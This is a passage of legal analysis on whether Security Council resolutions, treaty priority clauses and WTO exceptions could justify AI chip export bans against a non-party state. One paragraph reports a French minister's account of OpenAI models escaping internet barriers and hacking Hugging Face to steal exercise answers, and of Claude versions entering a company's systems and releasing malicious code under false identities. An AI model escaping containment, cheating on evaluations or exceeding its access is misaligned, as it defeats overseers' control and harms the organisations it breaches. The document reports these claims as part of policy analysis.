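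Resolution 1540, which imposed binding export controls, is a weaker precedent for an override. In paragraph 5 the Council decided that the new duties should not be interpreted as conflicting with or altering rights and obligations under the main nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties. Paragraph 5 does not mention trade agreements, so a state could still invoke Article 103 if a specific duty under the resolution conflicted with one. In negotiations over an AI resolution, C's allies would probably ask for a similar clause that also covered trade agreements.

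The North Korea resolutions come closest to what A would need. In 2017 the Council banned North Korean exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, among other goods, and capped the country's imports of refined petroleum. Resolution 2397, adopted that December, prohibits all states from supplying North Korea with industrial machinery and defines the ban by customs chapters 84 and 85, which include computers and integrated circuits. Under that definition, UN members already have a Charter obligation not to sell AI chips to North Korea, although the Council's concern was missiles and nuclear weapons.

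North Korea and Iran are not WTO members, so the sanctions on them did not test whether Council sanctions override WTO rights like C's. The Council also restricted diamonds from two WTO members, Sierra Leone in 2000 and Côte d'Ivoire in 2005, and neither brought a WTO complaint. This is only slight evidence that governments accept the priority of Council sanctions, because both countries had other reasons not to litigate.

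### May the Council legislate?

An embargo on C would be a familiar kind of Council response to a particular country or crisis. A resolution limiting AI training everywhere would be more like legislation, because it would set general rules for all states with no fixed end. The Council did this in resolution 1373, just over two weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it ordered every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets.

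When the Council debated the draft of resolution 1540, India objected that lawmaking by the Council could upset the balance between the Council and the General Assembly. Pakistan, then a Council member, said that fifteen states could not properly make such rules for everyone else, particularly when five of them had nuclear weapons and a veto. Pakistan still voted for the resolution, which passed unanimously. The British lawyer Matthew Happold had already argued in 2003 that resolution 1373 exceeded the Council's powers because it imposed general duties indefinitely without responding to a specific threat.

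The best argument against Council legislation is that states did not consent to it. They joined the UN on the understanding that the Council would act in emergencies, and otherwise kept the right to refuse new treaties. Article 26 of the Charter supports this view, because it makes the Council responsible for plans to regulate armaments but requires it to submit them to the members. If the Council could impose arms control under Chapter VII, that procedure would be largely unnecessary. The veto also makes such legislation unfair, because the United States and China could write limits on AI for other states and block any limits on themselves that they disliked.

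The case in favour starts with Article 39, which refers to "any threat to the peace" and does not require the threat to come from an identified state. The German lawyer Stefan Talmon argued in 2005 that the Council may legislate when a threat makes general rules necessary, provided they are proportionate and reflect the general will of the members. Nearly all states have reported to the Council on how they apply resolutions 1373 and 1540, which gives his view some support. The Council also has a practical reason to act early on an open-ended risk. If it had to wait until a particular laboratory lost control of a system, an order to stop training might come too late.

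The Charter's text better supports the argument that the Council has this power, but the precedents are narrower than a global limit on computing power. In 2001 and 2004 the Council dealt with terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, which states had already condemned in widely ratified treaties, and it mainly filled gaps concerning private actors. States have no comparable agreement on how powerful an AI system may be. A resolution to stop terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons would stay close to resolution 1540, but past practice offers much less support for one that prohibited every government and company from training a large model.

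### The Council's meeting on frontier AI

France tried to establish AI risk as a matter for the Council when it held the monthly presidency in September 2026. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired a meeting on the 23rd and later explained why in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). He wrote that in July, OpenAI models had bypassed barriers meant to keep them off the internet and broken into the platform Hugging Face to steal the answers to their exercise. He also wrote that versions of Anthropic's Claude had entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities. Barrot called models acting outside their designers' limits a real threat and said France considered the risk serious enough for the Council.

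According to the Center on International Cooperation, France also argued that AI makes dual-use expertise (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses) more accessible in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. This is the easier legal case to make, because the Council has treated the spread of chemical and biological weapons as a threat for decades. Liberia's ambassador took a broader view of the Council's competence, saying that any technology affecting warfare, sovereignty and geopolitical stability was "squarely within the purview of the Council", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

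In the American statement, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He added that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause, according to the Chinese state news agency's account by Shang and Tan (2026), *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. He objected to international control in general, so a better-drafted resolution would be unlikely to win him over.

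China took a more favourable view of the UN. In a speech reported by the Chinese news site 东南网 in *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said he wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and called for a global framework with broad consensus. But he also said that states have the right to choose AI technologies, products and services according to their needs and the market, and he criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology and pressure on countries to take sides. An order that kept chips from states outside a Western-led AI treaty would be hard to reconcile with that speech. China might accept a ban that applied equally to all, or one aimed at terrorists, since Fu wanted governments to combat their misuse of AI.

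Shang and Tan reported that Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls over AI and any dialogue to proceed by consensus. So three of the five permanent members had taken positions that would make it difficult to pass a binding resolution on frontier AI. Tony Oweke, the former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that a larger UN role depended on convincing Washington, which he called "an extremely uphill task".

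The experts who addressed the Council asked for less than a chip embargo. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for evaluation and verification (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for frontier AI licensing. The Council could impose Amodei's ban by extending resolution 1540, but licensing would require a kind of general legislation whose legality is disputed.

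France returned to the subject in November with a more modest proposal. Its ambassador, Jérôme Bonnafont, asked the Council to bring emerging technologies into the work of its sanctions committees, according to Kilani's *La France appelle à un encadrement international renforcé de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). These committees supervise existing embargoes, so they could clarify how a ban applies to AI chips without a new finding under Article 39. This would help A only if C were already under sanctions. Even non-binding language on technology can be contentious. In September, Council members had tense talks over such wording in a presidential statement on terrorism, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

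### Vetoes, vague terms and denial

A Chapter VII resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Abstaining does not count as a veto. This makes it practically impossible for the Council to impose AI limits on the United States and China, which have the most advanced developers, unless both allow it. If a resolution has no expiry date, one permanent member can also keep it in force by vetoing its repeal, which gives the others a reason to insist on a time limit.

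Governments may interpret vague terms in a Council resolution differently. In 2006 the Council banned sales of luxury goods to North Korea without defining them, and governments drew up different lists. The term "advanced AI chips" would cause the same problem, and its definition would need frequent revision as manufacturers changed their designs. If A refused a chip that other governments considered outside the ban, it would have to prove that the Council required the refusal.

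States also enforce clear bans unevenly. A panel of experts reported on violations of the North Korea sanctions, including petroleum imports above the cap, until Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate in March 2024. The sanctions remained binding, but the Council lost its main source of independent information about violations. Rules on chips would have a further gap, because Taiwan is not a UN member and Article 25 does not bind it. Taiwan's government might cooperate voluntarily, as it did in 2017 when it stopped trading with North Korea in line with the Council's sanctions.

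Disagreement over whether a measure is in force at all does more damage to Article 103. In 2015 six powers and Iran agreed to limit Iran's nuclear programme, and the Council lifted its sanctions in resolution 2231. Any participant in the agreement could report significant non-performance by Iran. The old sanctions, including those in resolutions 1696 and 1737, would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. This arrangement, known as snapback, reversed the usual effect of the veto, because a permanent member could use it to block continued relief but not to stop the sanctions from returning.

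Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. A resolution to continue the sanctions relief received only four votes on 19 September, and a Chinese and Russian proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later. The three European governments and the United States considered the sanctions restored from the night of 27 September. Iran, China and Russia argued that the notice had no effect because the Europeans had themselves broken the agreement and skipped its dispute procedure. In October the same three states declared that resolution 2231 and the Council's restrictions on Iran had expired on the 18th. The two sides still disagreed at the end of 2025.

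For a company deciding whether to ship to Iran, the answer therefore depends partly on which government regulates it. The European reading fits the text of resolution 2231 better, since the procedure required a notice and a 30-day wait and gave no other state the power to reject the notice. But two permanent members hold the opposing view, and no court has ruled on it. If A relied on a similarly disputed ban on chips, C would argue that A had no Charter obligation, and an adjudicator would have to resolve that before applying Article 103.

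### Letting a treaty body refer cases to the Council

Negotiators could combine an AI treaty with Security Council decisions. The treaty would contain the detailed rules and inspections, and its governing body would report serious violations to the Council, which could then issue a binding decision. The treaty would not need priority over trade agreements in ordinary cases, because a Council decision could take priority over those agreements when a violation threatened the peace.

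The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, provides for referring non-compliance to the Security Council. Under Article XII, inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the agency's Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to correct the problem and reports it to the agency's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule for particularly grave cases. If such a case is also urgent, the convention's Executive Council can take it directly to the Security Council and the Assembly.

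Iran's referral led to binding measures. The IAEA Board voted in February 2006 to report Iran to the Security Council, which demanded a suspension of enrichment in July and imposed trade restrictions in December. The Board's findings gave the Council a more credible technical record than any single government could have produced.

Other referrals achieved little. The Board reported North Korea to the Council in February 2003, but the Council adopted no resolution until the country tested missiles in 2006. The Board reported Syria in 2011 over a suspected secret reactor, and the Council took no action.

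The handling of Syria's chemical weapons is a closer model for AI. On 27 September 2013, the Executive Council of the Chemical Weapons Convention adopted a timetable for destroying them. Hours later, in resolution 2118, the Security Council decided that Syria must comply with it. Syria had agreed to apply the convention provisionally, but the convention did not enter into force for Syria until 14 October. The Security Council had therefore made a treaty body's decision binding on a state that was not yet a full party. It could also make decisions by an AI treaty's Technical Body binding, even on a state like C that had never agreed to the treaty.

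A referral clause limited to violations would not cover non-parties such as C, because a state cannot violate a treaty it has not joined. The treaty could instead require its governing body to report to the Council any AI development that appeared to threaten the peace. Without such a clause, A or B could still raise the matter, because Article 35 of the Charter lets any UN member bring a dangerous situation to the Council.

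Referral alone does not give A a Charter obligation. If the treaty body reported C in March, A refused in April and the Council ordered an embargo in December, Article 103 would not protect A's refusal for the months before the embargo unless the Council's decision also covered earlier refusals. A permanent member could also end the process at any point to protect itself or an ally. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions on Syria over chemical weapons, even though investigators working for the UN and the Chemical Weapons Convention's own organisation had found Syrian forces responsible for attacks.

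## Writing a priority clause into an AI treaty

If the Security Council does not act, governments negotiating an AI treaty can still write their own priority clause. The clause could put limits on AI chips above trade rules between A and B, two states that accept it. It could not take away the trade rights of C, a state that has not accepted it, and it would not give the treaty the rank of the Charter.

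### What the Vienna Convention allows

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties determines what a priority clause can do, mainly in Articles 30, 34, 41 and 59. The United States, which any strict AI treaty would need, has never ratified the convention, but its government accepts much of it as customary law.

Article 30 covers successive treaties on the same subject:

- If a treaty specifies that it is subject to another treaty, or that it is not to be considered incompatible with it, the other treaty prevails.
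- If every party to the earlier treaty has joined the later one, the earlier treaty applies only where the two are compatible.
- If only some have joined, the later treaty prevails between states that belong to both. Between a state that belongs to both and a state that belongs to only one, the treaty they share governs.

The main WTO agreements date from 1994, so an AI treaty would be the later treaty. If the two count as treaties on the same subject, the AI treaty would prevail between A and B even without a priority clause. A and C share only the WTO agreements, which would continue to govern the chip sale. Lawyers usually date a treaty from its adoption, so the AI treaty would still be the later one even if C joined the WTO after the AI treaty was adopted.

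Article 30 mentions clauses that make a treaty yield to another treaty, but not clauses that claim priority over one. The parties to a treaty can all agree that it should yield without taking rights away from anyone else. A claim to priority takes rights away from the other treaty's parties, so it binds only those that have accepted it.

These rules determine which treaty governs each of A's relationships, but they do not free A from its obligations under either treaty. If A refuses the licence, it may break its trade obligations to C. If it grants the licence after the Technical Body has refused authorisation, it breaks the AI treaty, and B can complain. The International Law Commission concluded that a state in this position owes separate duties to each partner, and that no general rule can determine which treaty it should perform. If A chose to meet its obligations to C and its breach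 of the AI treaty was serious enough, B might be able to suspend that treaty between itself and A under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention.

Article 34 protects C directly, because a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent. Under Article 35, the third state must accept an obligation expressly and in writing. A could therefore ask C to sign a letter accepting only the priority clause, without joining the treaty, perhaps in return for a supply of chips in monitored data centres. Article 38 recognises that a treaty rule can also come to bind third states as customary law, but that requires wide and consistent practice, which a new AI treaty would not have.

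Article 41 lets some parties to a multilateral treaty change it between themselves if the treaty provides for such changes. If it doesn't, they can still make a change that the treaty does not prohibit, as long as it does not affect the other parties' rights or undermine the treaty's purpose. A and B could therefore agree not to complain about the Technical Body's checks on chips they sell each other. The preference for fellow parties in the draft by Scher and colleagues is harder to justify this way. C has a WTO right to treatment as good as B's, and Article 41 does not allow a change that defeats that right. WTO appeal judges have also doubted whether members can use Article 41 to alter the WTO agreements.

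Under Article 59, a later treaty can end an earlier one only if all the parties to the earlier treaty conclude the later one on the same subject. They must also intend the later treaty to govern the matter, or the two must be so incompatible that states cannot apply them together. An AI treaty could therefore end the WTO agreements only if every WTO member joined it, and none of them would want that result. Article 59 would matter more between two AI treaties. If states began with a framework convention like the one Singapore raised, and all its parties later concluded a treaty with strict limits, the second treaty could replace the first. *Successive Treaties*, a chapter in a textbook on treaty law, explains that lawyers have to read Articles 30 and 59 together, and that the rules in Article 30 are residual, meaning they apply when the parties have not settled the matter themselves.

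Lawyers also ask which rule is more specific. A would argue that a treaty on AI chips is more specific than one on trade in all goods. C would reply that a rule on export bans addresses the refused licence more specifically than a treaty on the dangers of AI does. The International Law Commission accepts that the more specific rule normally prevails, but says context decides whether specificity or date matters more. It also lists harm to third-party beneficiaries as a reason not to prefer the more specific rule, which favours C.

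### Clauses in existing treaties

The most useful model for an AI treaty's priority clause is Article 104 of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which took effect between Canada, Mexico and the United States in 1994. NAFTA generally prevailed over the three countries' other agreements, but Article 104 made an exception for listed environmental treaties, including those on endangered species, the ozone layer and hazardous waste. If NAFTA was inconsistent with specific trade obligations in one of these treaties, Article 104 provided that those obligations "shall prevail to the extent of the inconsistency". A government that had several equally effective and reasonably available ways to comply with the environmental treaty had to choose the one least inconsistent with NAFTA.

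These conditions mattered in an arbitration against Canada. In November 1995 Canada stopped exports of waste containing PCBs, which are toxic industrial chemicals, and the American waste company S.D. Myers brought a claim. Canada cited the Basel Convention, the listed treaty on hazardous waste. But NAFTA gave that convention priority only once it was in force for all three countries, and the United States had not ratified it. In 2000 the tribunal added that, even if the United States had ratified it, Canada would have had to choose whichever equally effective means restricted trade least. If A relied on a similar clause, C would ask why A could not have sold the chips under supervision.

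NAFTA's successor, the US-Mexico-Canada agreement, had no such article when the three governments signed it in 2018. They added one through the *Protocol of Amendment* (Canada Treaty Series, 2020), signed in December 2019. The new article lists seven environmental treaties but not the Basel Convention. A party's trade obligations "shall not preclude the Party from taking a particular measure" to comply with a listed treaty, as long as the measure's primary purpose is not to impose a disguised restriction on trade.

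This wording may be more useful to a government defending an export control because it drops the requirement to choose the least inconsistent option, though it looks weaker since it does not rank the treaties. It still protects only measures taken to comply with an obligation, so a government that merely had permission to restrict trade could not rely on it. The three governments can extend the list in writing to "any other environmental or conservation agreement". An AI safety treaty is neither, so adding one would probably require a formal amendment.

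The new article also addresses the problem that C presents. It covers each party's own obligations under the listed treaties, even if the other two countries have not joined them. The list includes the 1946 whaling convention, which Canada left in 1982. Canada has therefore accepted that its partners' obligations under a treaty it has left can excuse a restriction on trade with it. If A and C had a trade agreement with a similar clause that listed the AI treaty, A could invoke the clause against C, because C had accepted it in the trade agreement. But the clause would not protect A under the WTO agreements.

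The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea uses the more familiar method of claiming priority over older treaties. Under Article 311, it "shall prevail, as between States Parties," over four 1958 conventions on the sea. The United States joined the 1958 conventions but not the 1982 one, so the older treaties still govern its treaty relations on the sea with countries such as the United Kingdom, which belongs to both sets. C would be in the same position as the United States. Article 311 also requires that parties' other agreements not impair fellow parties' rights under the convention, which would be a sensible rule for an AI treaty whose members depend on one another's restraint.

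Negotiators who cannot agree on priority sometimes include both positions in the text. The Cartagena Protocol of 2000 regulates trade in living genetically modified organisms, and large crop exporters wanted it to leave their WTO rights untouched. Its preamble provides that the protocol "shall not be interpreted as implying a change in the rights and obligations" of parties under existing agreements. The next recital adds that this is "not intended to subordinate this Protocol to other international agreements". Each side can cite the recital it asked for, but neither recital gives an adjudicator much help in deciding which agreement prevails.

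UNESCO's *Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions* (2005) puts a similar compromise in an operative article. Article 20 requires parties to make the convention and their other treaties mutually supportive, "without subordinating this Convention to any other treaty". Its second paragraph says that nothing in the convention modifies the parties' rights and obligations under other treaties. The second paragraph would probably decide a direct conflict, because a treaty that leaves every other obligation unchanged cannot excuse a breach of one. The first paragraph can still help a state argue for a sympathetic reading of an unclear trade rule. An AI treaty that copied Article 20 would give A that argument but would not override its obligations under other treaties.

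The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) provides even less basis for an override. Article 27 allows parties to keep applying their existing agreements on the same subjects if they do so in a way "not inconsistent with the object and purpose" of the convention. Under the same article, EU members apply EU rules among themselves. The article coordinates different sets of AI rules and does not mention trade obligations.

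### A model clause

The International Law Commission advises states to write conflict clauses that are clear and refer to specific provisions, to link them to a way of settling disputes, and to remember that they may not affect third parties' rights. A clause for an AI treaty with the trade provisions of the draft by Scher and colleagues could read:

> 1. Between Parties, this Agreement prevails over any other agreement, except the Charter of the United Nations, to the extent that the other agreement would prevent a measure that this Agreement requires.
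> 2. This Agreement requires a Party to refuse an export if the Technical Body has refused to authorise it.
> 3. A later agreement between Parties displaces paragraph 1 only if it refers expressly to this Article.
> 4. This Article does not affect the rights of non-parties. Each Party shall seek an equivalent clause in its trade and investment agreements with them.
> 5. An independent arbitral tribunal shall decide disputes between Parties about this Article.

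Paragraph 4, which borrows the North American method, requires A to ask C for a clause in their trade agreement, but C may refuse or demand something in return. An annex could make paragraph 1 more precise by naming the trade rules most likely to conflict with the treaty, such as those against export bans and unequal treatment.

| Relationship | Which obligation governs? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, under their existing trade agreements | The AI treaty | B cannot rely on its trade rights to defeat chip controls that the AI treaty requires |
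| A and C | The trade obligation | A is responsible for breaking it, unless a trade exception excuses the refusal |
| A and B, after a new trade deal without a matching clause | Open | Paragraph 3 favours the AI treaty; Article 30 of the Vienna Convention favours the later deal |

The first result covers chips that B wants to buy. If the Technical Body holds up a shipment from A to B because it cannot track the chips, B might have a good WTO complaint about the delay, but it has agreed with A that the AI treaty comes first. A trade panel might not give effect to that agreement.

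A and C are in the position Article 30 describes for states with only one treaty in common, so A's duty to B does not excuse it from its obligations to C. The clause may even make A's conduct look more deliberate, because A knew when it joined the AI treaty that it could have to refuse exports to a WTO partner. The same reasoning applies to the closed data centre if A and C have an investment treaty.

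The later trade deal is a harder case. Suppose A and B agree in 2032 to remove all export restrictions on computer hardware, without mentioning the AI treaty. B could argue that states can undo any rule they have made, including paragraph 3, and that the newer agreement prevails. A could answer that both governments knew how to displace the clause and chose not to. A has the better argument here, because the International Law Commission accepts that a later treaty need not prevail where the parties intended otherwise. B's argument would be much stronger if the trade deal contained a general clause like NAFTA's, giving it priority over all other agreements.

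The other parties to the AI treaty accepted limits on the understanding that A and B would do the same, and a private deal that let chips move without tracking would defeat that bargain. Article 41 does not allow two parties to modify a treaty in a way that affects the others' rights. Even if the deal governed relations between A and B, the others could hold both responsible for breaking the AI treaty.

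### Disputes the clause would leave

Article 30 applies only to treaties on the "same subject-matter", a phrase the Vienna Convention does not define. On a strict reading, an AI safety treaty and a trade agreement cover different subjects because their names, purposes and institutions differ, so it does not matter which came later. *ILC Report on "Fragmentation" is Out and Favors Close WTO-International Law Link* (2006), a post on a trade law blog, contrasts the International Law Commission's work with WTO rulings such as *Indonesia – Autos*. In that 1998 case, over tax and tariff breaks for a "national car", the panel treated a shared subject as one condition for a conflict between treaties. Koskenniemi argued in his study for the Commission that this test leads to absurd results.

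His reasoning applies to the chip sale. "Trade" and "safety" are labels lawyers attach to a problem, and a single shipment can fall under both. If treaties with different labels could never conflict, a state could escape the rules on conflict by choosing how to describe the problem. Koskenniemi preferred to ask whether performing one treaty affects performance of the other. A's refusal to ship 50,000 chips plainly affects its performance of the WTO agreements.

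The study group's collective conclusions are more cautious. Under them, the later treaty has its strongest claim to priority when both treaties belong to the same field or institution. For treaties from different fields, such as trade and the environment, being later does not necessarily give a treaty priority, and states should try to accommodate both. Between A and B, an express clause largely avoids this dispute because they have agreed which treaty prevails, whatever the scope of Article 30. The dispute makes little difference to C, which keeps its trade rights on either view.

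The draft by Scher and colleagues creates another difficulty, because its presumption of denial leaves room for exceptions. If A refuses the licence without sending the application to the Technical Body, the AI treaty has not required that refusal, so paragraph 1 of the model clause does not cover it. Negotiators could extend the clause to every measure the treaty permits. That would protect governments that act quickly, but it would let A block a sale to help a domestic AI company and call the decision a safety measure. A better option would be to keep the narrow clause and oblige governments to send every application to the Technical Body, whose written decisions would show what the treaty required.

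That solution gives the Technical Body a great deal of power, and the draft puts it under an Executive Council that would start with two members, the United States and China, and could admit others. Scher and colleagues want few governments to have a say in changing the agreement so that it can adapt quickly as AI develops. This design is reasonable for adjusting a limit on computing power after a technical advance, but poor for deciding whether the treaty overrides another state's trade rights.

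Both council members have large commercial interests in AI hardware. Neither could outvote the other if they disagreed, and a smaller party might suspect that any agreement between them divided the market. The International Law Commission recommends paying special attention to the independence of whoever settles a conflict between treaties from different fields. The model clause therefore sends disputes to an arbitral tribunal, although the United States and China might refuse to let arbitrators review their decisions.

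An independent tribunal under the AI treaty would still have no authority over C. A WTO panel would hear C's complaint under the WTO agreements, and international courts tend to hold states to the treaty that each court administers. One of the few cases on successive treaties that the International Law Commission found was *Slivenko v. Latvia* (2002). The European Court of Human Rights held that Latvia could not use an earlier treaty with Russia, on the withdrawal of Russian troops, to limit the application of the European Convention on Human Rights, which Latvia had ratified later.

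### Why membership may matter more

If every state that bought AI chips joined the treaty, no state would be in C's position. The WTO's 166 members form 13,695 possible pairs. If 100 members joined an AI treaty, its priority clause would apply in 36 per cent of those pairs. If 150 joined, it would apply in 82 per cent, and the number of possible WTO complainants outside the treaty would fall from 66 to 16. Trade is far less evenly distributed than this calculation assumes, so one large buyer outside the treaty could matter more than dozens of small ones. Even so, bringing a state into the treaty removes more legal risk than any improvement to a clause that the state has not accepted.

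The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best evidence for putting membership first. The protocol phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the CFCs then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Article 4 required parties to stop importing the main controlled chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and to stop exporting them to non-parties in 1993. Parties also stopped importing products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, from non-parties. A country outside the protocol therefore risked losing its suppliers and its customers. The protocol now has 198 parties, including every UN member.

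It achieved this without a priority clause over trade agreements. On a mechanical reading of Article 30, the WTO agreements could even have prevailed between states that belonged to both, because they came later. No government ever challenged the protocol's trade measures, either under the GATT system before 1995 or at the WTO afterwards. The measures operated for decades without a ruling, so their legality remains untested, and the states with a reason to complain gradually became parties.

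Trade restrictions were only one reason for countries to join the protocol. Developing countries had ten extra years to meet their main obligations. In 1990 governments agreed to create a fund to pay for the switch to other chemicals, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. South Korea, which exported many manufactured goods, also joined in 1992, and studies of the protocol often cite the trade measures as a reason. Because the protocol combined money, extra time and market access, it is hard to say how much the trade restrictions achieved alone.

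The protocol also exempted a non-party from the trade bans if the parties' annual meeting found that it fully complied with the controls and had supplied data to prove it. A similar rule in an AI treaty would let C buy chips if it accepted the same monitoring as B. C would have less reason to join, but A's restrictions would be easier to defend under trade law than a preference for members, because A could say that they depended on how customers controlled the chips.

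Scher and colleagues also rely on recruitment. They expect the American-Chinese coalition to attract nearly all other states by offering security benefits and access to AI infrastructure, with economic sanctions available if these fail. Their safety argument also depends on wide membership. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would probably last only a couple of years before the next competitor caught up. A treaty that left out many capable states would therefore fail at its main task even if its priority clause worked.

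The CFC precedent is less reassuring for AI chips. Industry found substitutes for most uses of CFCs, so a country could give them up and still have refrigeration. But a government that accepted a cap on training might believe it was surrendering a lasting military or economic advantage. Being refused chips would also harm a non-party more than being refused CFCs, so C would have more reason both to join the treaty and to sue.

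Restricting trade with non-parties does not always persuade a great power to join a treaty. The Basel Convention generally prohibits parties from trading hazardous waste with non-parties, and nearly every country has joined, but the United States has not. American waste still crosses borders legally because the convention lets parties make separate agreements with non-parties if those agreements meet certain environmental conditions. If a major chip buyer stayed outside an AI treaty, its suppliers would press for the same kind of exception.

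The record of AI treaties so far is also modest. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found uneven interest in the Council of Europe convention outside the organisation's membership. Eleven non-member states helped negotiate it, none of them from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the convention's committee as observers only in 2025, after governments had settled the text. A chip treaty that began with a similar group would leave out many of the countries now building data centres.

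An AI treaty would probably need years to approach the Montreal Protocol's membership. Because the priority clause would bind only the treaty's parties, it would protect A least during those years, when A would have the most non-party customers to turn away. For each refused sale, A would need a defence that C had already accepted, such as an exception in the trade agreement.

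## AI export bans under the rules of the World Trade Organization

A and C both belong to the WTO, so both have accepted the exceptions in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). A needs an exception only if refusing C the 50,000 chips breaks a GATT rule. C would argue that the refusal breaks Article I, which requires equal treatment of members, and Article XI, which bans most export restrictions.

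### Whether the refusal breaks a rule

Under Article I, a member that gives an advantage to a product destined for any country must "immediately and unconditionally" give the same advantage to like products destined for every WTO member. The rule covers export formalities as well as tariffs. A presumes approval for chip sales to buyers in B and denial for sales of the same chips to buyers in C, so C has a simple argument that A is violating Article I.

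A could answer that any country can earn the better treatment by joining the AI treaty. A GATT panel rejected a similar argument in 1952. Belgium had exempted imports from a levy if they came from countries with a family-allowance system like its own, and the panel found that this broke Article I. Later panels have not treated every condition as a breach. A would therefore have a stronger case if licences depended on how the buyer secures the chips rather than on whether its government has joined a treaty.

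Article XI of the GATT forbids prohibitions and restrictions on exports, other than duties, taxes and charges, and expressly includes those imposed through export licences. In 1988 a GATT panel found that Japan had violated it by taking up to three months to issue licences for semiconductor exports. In 1999 a WTO panel held that a discretionary import licensing system is by nature a restriction, because officials may refuse a licence. Refusing a licence outright restricts trade more than delaying it or having the discretion to refuse it.

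*Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) nevertheless calls the legality of American chip controls "a surprisingly close call". No panel has decided whether an export control imposed for security reasons breaks Article I or Article XI. When Czechoslovakia challenged American export licensing in 1949, the GATT's members rejected its complaint by 17 votes to 1. They relied on the security exception and did not decide whether the United States had broken Article I. Jaffe adds that "export licences" in Article XI might mean only licences that divide up a quota.

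The argument about quotas would not help A much, because refusing a sale is a prohibition whatever kind of licence the exporter needed. The lack of rulings is weak evidence that export controls comply with the GATT, since governments have mostly avoided bringing such cases. C would probably prove at least a breach of Article XI.

The AI treaty would not change that starting point. Under WTO guidance that Jaffe cites, members should notify the WTO of restrictions they adopt under other treaties, including the Montreal Protocol and the Basel Convention, and name a WTO provision that justifies each one. C would not have to prove that it had lost business. It could also challenge A's rules before A refused any licence, if those rules required officials to break the GATT.

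How A runs its licensing system would matter even if an exception covered the ban. In *China – Raw Materials*, a panel accepted that a government may require licences to carry out a restriction that another GATT provision justifies. But it objected to officials having undefined discretion to refuse licences, which it considered a further restriction. A presumption of denial is open to the same objection unless the treaty's Technical Body publishes the grounds on which it grants exceptions.

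### China's complaint against the United States

The closest WTO case is DS615, China's complaint about US chip controls. According to the US Trade Representative's office, China requested consultations on 12 December 2022 over controls on advanced chips, supercomputer items, chipmaking equipment, and related services and technologies. Consultations are the compulsory first stage of a WTO dispute. China cited Articles I and XI, among other provisions, and accused the US of using security as a pretext for preserving its technological lead.

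The United States agreed to talk but replied that national security is a political matter that WTO dispute settlement can neither review nor resolve. In January 2025 China added that the updated American rules presumed that exports to some other countries would be approved. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues divides the world in much the same way, so a ruling in DS615 would be the best available guide to A's position.

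The dispute had still not reached a panel when Jaffe published his article. China has kept up the political pressure, and in June 2026 its commerce ministry urged Washington to stop "discriminatory measures" (闫, 2026, *China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply*). China may have little to gain from a ruling that the United States would probably ignore. It also restricts exports, including gallium and germanium, and a strict reading of Article XI could count against those controls.

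### Models and cloud access

Export controls can also cut off access to an AI model without stopping any goods at a border. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used them to force the American developer Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Customers normally use such models over the internet, while the weights, the numerical values that training produces, stay on the provider's servers.

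Remote access to an AI model is a service, so the relevant WTO treaty is the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Its equal-treatment rule, Article II, protects the services and service suppliers of other members. A model that an American company provides is an American service from an American supplier, so Article II offers little protection to a foreign customer who loses access to it. GATS also has no general ban on export restrictions. Its rules on market access and national treatment mostly apply to sectors that each member has chosen to list, and they too protect foreign suppliers.

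A foreign government would have a better case if a control harmed one of its own service companies. C could argue that the closed data centre was such a company, operating on A's territory, but A would need to have listed the service the centre provided. Even then, A could invoke the GATS security exception, which the Cato Institute describes as largely identical to the GATT's.

Weights are harder to classify. A drive that contains them is a good when it crosses a border, but WTO members have never agreed whether a download is a good or a service. Under current WTO law, A would take less legal risk by cutting off C's remote access to models than by refusing to sell it chips.

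### Health, conservation and disguised discrimination

Article XX of the GATT lists general exceptions. Paragraph (b) covers measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health, and paragraph (g) covers measures relating to the conservation of exhaustible natural resources. Paragraph (g) does not help A, because chips are manufactured goods and the treaty does not conserve the materials used to make them.

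The health exception is more promising, since the treaty's supporters believe that uncontrolled AI could kill huge numbers of people. Adjudicators decide whether a measure is necessary by weighing the importance of its aim, its contribution to that aim and its effect on trade, and by considering whether a less restrictive measure would work as well. In a 2001 case about asbestos, the WTO's appeal judges allowed governments to rely in good faith on a qualified and respected minority of scientists, so A would not have to prove a scientific consensus on AI risk.

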